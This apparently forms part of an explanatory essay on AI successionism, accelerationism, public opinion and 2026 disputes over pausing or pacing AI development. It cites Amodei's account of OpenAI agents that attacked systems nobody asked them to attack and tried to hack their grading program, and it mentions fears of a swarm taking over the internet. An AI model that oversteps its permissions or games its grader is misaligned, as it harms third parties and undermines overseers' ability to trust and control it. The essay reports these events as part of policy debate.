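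Bostrom also warns of the opposite danger, that AI could leap ahead as soon as a pause ended if chips and algorithms had kept improving during it. People would then have had no time to get used to the stages in between. Someone who fears that leap can't also be confident that nobody will want to restart development.

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks there is little risk that a stop to AI development would last extremely long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she says that if the technology is so good, people won't forget about it. She compares those who worry about an extremely long stop to a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

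Her argument is persuasive about humanity as a whole, but even a temporary halt could outlast people now alive. For a 75-year-old, a 30-year halt is effectively permanent. Some supporters of a pause want one that long. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan for a global pause that would hopefully last decades, and that people might reinforce so it could continue indefinitely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

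How likely a pause is to become permanent depends partly on who pauses. If the leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, though Bostrom says any such lead is now only a few months. A strictly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. A treaty could reduce that danger by setting an end date or by stating what evidence of safety would allow work to resume.

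A pause can be worthwhile despite a small chance that it becomes permanent, even for someone who counts only people alive today. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that a pause would halve this risk and be short enough that few people would die in the meantime. On Bostrom's figures, people would live another 40 years on average without the launch and 1,400 after a safe one. Launching now would then give an average of 1,120 more years of life. Pausing would give 1,260 if the pause ends and 40 if it never does, so pausing is better if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. For someone who also counts future generations, even a century's pause would matter little, provided it eventually ended.

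## Who holds the view today and what the sides want from governments

The evolutionary argument can affect how fast AI develops only if people with money, skill or political power believe it. Outsiders know about these believers mostly through journalists who have talked to them.

### How common the view is

In September 2025, Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. She writes that wanting AI to replace humanity is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential.

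The symposium is good evidence that successionists can attract well-placed listeners, but not of how many successionists there are. The guests came by invitation, and not all of them agreed with Faggella. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. If Faggella was right, successionism is rare everywhere else. Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell how senior the people from AI companies were.

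David Price made a more cautious estimate in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay about people he called "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him calling their view "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Richard Sutton told Price that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK for AIs to wipe humans out if humans really were holding the universe back. Landymore points out in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton is a revered researcher but doesn't make the decisions at a big technology company.

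Price also asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft. Lanier often hears AI researchers say at dinners and parties that people unfairly favour humans over AI. He thinks that few people believe humans should get out of the way, but that those few are "positioned in stations of great influence".

The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, gave the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi a similar estimate in June 2026. At one conference, a man told Sun he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite" and doesn't think they are common inside the AI companies. Most of the researchers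 she describes are building AI for other reasons. Some are hopeful about it, some think it will come anyway, and some want to be rich before machines take most of the jobs.

Samuel, Price, Lanier and Sun were all giving personal impressions, and people tend to remember shocking remarks better than ordinary ones. A survey could do better if it asked people whether they would welcome an AI successor. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or something equally bad, and the median answer was 5%. That doesn't show how many of them would welcome such a successor, because people can dread an outcome they think is likely.

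The number of successionists also depends on whether the term covers people who want to become digital beings themselves. Torres thinks this would end the human species too, and quotes Dario Amodei's remark that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but Amodei would not count as a successionist on most definitions.

Supporters of e/acc are easier to find because they state their support publicly. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in the computer company of Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc. Sam Altman once joked to Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me." But using the label or joking with Verdon is not evidence that someone supports successionism.

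### What Musk meant by "biological bootloader"

Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader". He had used the same phrase in August 2014, when the idea frightened him. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a tweet from that month in which he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Alvy (2015), in *Superinteligencias futuras*, gives the rest of the tweet in Spanish, in which Musk added that this unfortunately looked more and more likely.

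The AI researcher Gary Marcus concluded that Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, that Musk had recast his old warning but still worried about AI safety.

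Musk wrote the post during an exchange about a new name for AI. Donald Trump had just issued an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk announced on 4 October that he would use the new name. Another user remarked that Musk had been calling it that in 2014, and Musk's post was a comment on this remark. He may only have been joking about his old tweet.

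The metaphor favours Marcus's reading, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main program is running. But Musk didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards, and three weeks earlier he had backed a call to slow AI. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that he wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI as capable as humans is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Someone who didn't mind whether humans survived would have little reason to say that. One short post is weak evidence of what Musk wants, and it doesn't show how many others agree with him.

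### What the American public thinks

The public is much less keen on speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026, reports that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll summarised by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

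These results are about the speed and danger of AI, not whether it should succeed humanity. A person who fears that AI might kill everyone could still accept a gentle handover to a kind and conscious machine. Torres claims in a later essay that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings. That can't be literally true, because some people at Faggella's symposium want one. But the polls are evidence against any claim that Americans have agreed to take the risk, since eight people said "too fast" for each one who said "too slowly". Olle Häggström would require a solid majority of the whole world to be in favour before anyone launched a superintelligence.

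Other polling is somewhat encouraging for accelerationists. Sun says that when the polling firm Blue Rose asks people about possible results of AI, advances in health and science are among the most popular. People want the cures that Marc Andreessen promises, but Sun says they keep asking where those cures are. She thinks only real treatments, not advertisements about future ones, will change their minds.

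### What accelerationists want and why

Accelerationists mostly want governments to interfere little with AI development. They oppose licences for training or releasing a model, and want few rules that apply before release. Many also want developers to be free to publish open models, whose weights anyone can download. Licensing works poorly for open models, because a regulator who withdraws a licence can't recall the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

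Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas it calls enemies of progress. The precautionary principle is to treat a new technology as potentially dangerous until someone shows that it is safe. Webb Wright (2026) notes in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* that a United Nations scientific panel recommended in September 2026 that AI companies follow this principle.

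In 2025, US policy moved much closer to what accelerationists want. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan, in which it encouraged open models and promised to remove rules that slowed the industry. Accelerationists had good access to the people making these decisions. Peter Thiel funded Trump's campaign in 2016, and Andreessen did so in 2024. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI.

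But access doesn't show that the evolutionary argument persuaded anyone. Trump's order replacing Biden's listed its aims as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Carson also used the phrase "human flourishing" when he disagreed with the successionists in New York.

A person's attitude to China can help show whether they oppose slowing AI because they see it as the next stage of evolution. Someone who holds that view has no obvious reason to care whether Americans or Chinese build it. Trump cares a great deal, and when AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, he called it a "SICK conspiracy" spread to help China. His stated reason was national rivalry, which doesn't depend on any claim about evolution.

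Many opponents of regulation also have commercial reasons, and a company can want light regulation for the sake of its profits without having an opinion about the future of intelligence. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, and small companies find it harder than large ones to pay for lawyers and safety tests. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

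The belief that AI is inevitable has probably had more influence than the belief that machines deserve to succeed us. Wright argues that the race with China depends on the belief in inevitability, because there is no point in hurrying to build something first if both countries could decide not to build it. Sun says "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow or regulate AI, and she thinks it discourages talented young people from working on safety. She says the insult has been extremely effective in Washington too.

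### The dispute over pacing AI

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI.

Amodei had already asked for stricter rules in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

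By September Amodei also wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Little harm resulted, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

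Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

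Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. He compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that researchers have models worth studying, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also cares about the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

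Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and pace the most advanced development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release.

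A company that takes 120 days to produce each model, and uses each model to help build the next, would produce about six generations in two years. A 60-day wait between models would reduce that to about four, and a 90-day wait to about three and a half. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model while they waited. The wait would therefore slow self-improvement but not stop it. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

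*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Yet *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that keep new competitors out.

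David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, makes the same accusation. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He had several other replies to calls for a slowdown:

- Fears about AI are "becoming a panic", as he put it in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and safety is the developers' responsibility.
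- Companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission, according to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.
- Courts should make companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of officials approving models in advance. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Europe has already chosen stricter product liability, under rules that start on 9 December.

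Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, but it would fall behind its competitors. An agreement to slow down together might break competition law, which is why Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harms, because they expect to pay for them. It works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

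Sacks has a stronger argument about small companies. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that much computation to train GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023. But if a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁵ operations now costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the leading companies.

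None of Sacks's objections depends on evolution. Ben Goertzel does use evolution in his reply to Amodei, but to explain human behavior rather than to justify AI. He thinks natural selection left humans torn between helping themselves and helping their group, and that they hide the conflict by telling themselves flattering stories. That theory applies as much to investors who say deregulation is good for humanity as to Amodei, and Goertzel admits it applies to him too.

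Some critics of Amodei want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that is winning the race. Karpf also rejects the idea that the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

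People who want to slow AI also disagree about where it should end up, and not all of them want humans to stay in charge. In a letter that Torres quotes, Scott Alexander wants to give scientists time to solve alignment before going ahead. He says banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave." One reader was shocked that so many people in AI safety would prefer a utopia run by AI to ordinary human progress.

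### Positions between the two sides

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in the essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin agrees that technology has done people enormous good, but thinks some technologies make it easier to attack and others easier to defend. He wants to speed up the defensive ones, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving any single authority control over everyone.

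Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in four years and the defence against it in six, so that people are exposed for two years. If AI made all research twice as fast, the two would arrive after two and three years, and the exposure would shrink to one year, which favours general acceleration. But if the defence needed factories and clinical trials that AI could hardly speed up, it might still take five years, and people would be exposed for three. Buterin's approach of speeding up only the defence, so that it arrived in three years, would remove the exposure. It is the best approach in this example, provided people can tell in advance which technologies are defensive. With AI that is often hard, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders.

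In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running, and those bodies could not approve one owner's chips without approving everyone's. This partly answers Verdon's fear that whoever enforces a pause will keep the only powerful AI. Governments would still have to agree on the system and build it into the chips beforehand.

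In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Venkatesh Rao says that accelerationists themselves should support pacing. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular among soldiers, which means that people who move carefully arrive sooner because they make fewer mistakes. Nuclear power is a possible precedent, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped hold the industry back for decades.

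Suppose, for illustration, that pacing would delay advanced AI by one year, and that a serious accident would lead governments to halt all development for ten. Pacing would then bring advanced AI sooner, on average, if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points. This argument would not persuade an accelerationist who expects only small accidents or thinks governments could not enforce a halt. But someone who wants AI quickly for the cures it could bring has a reason to compare the two delays, and can do so without giving up any belief about evolution.
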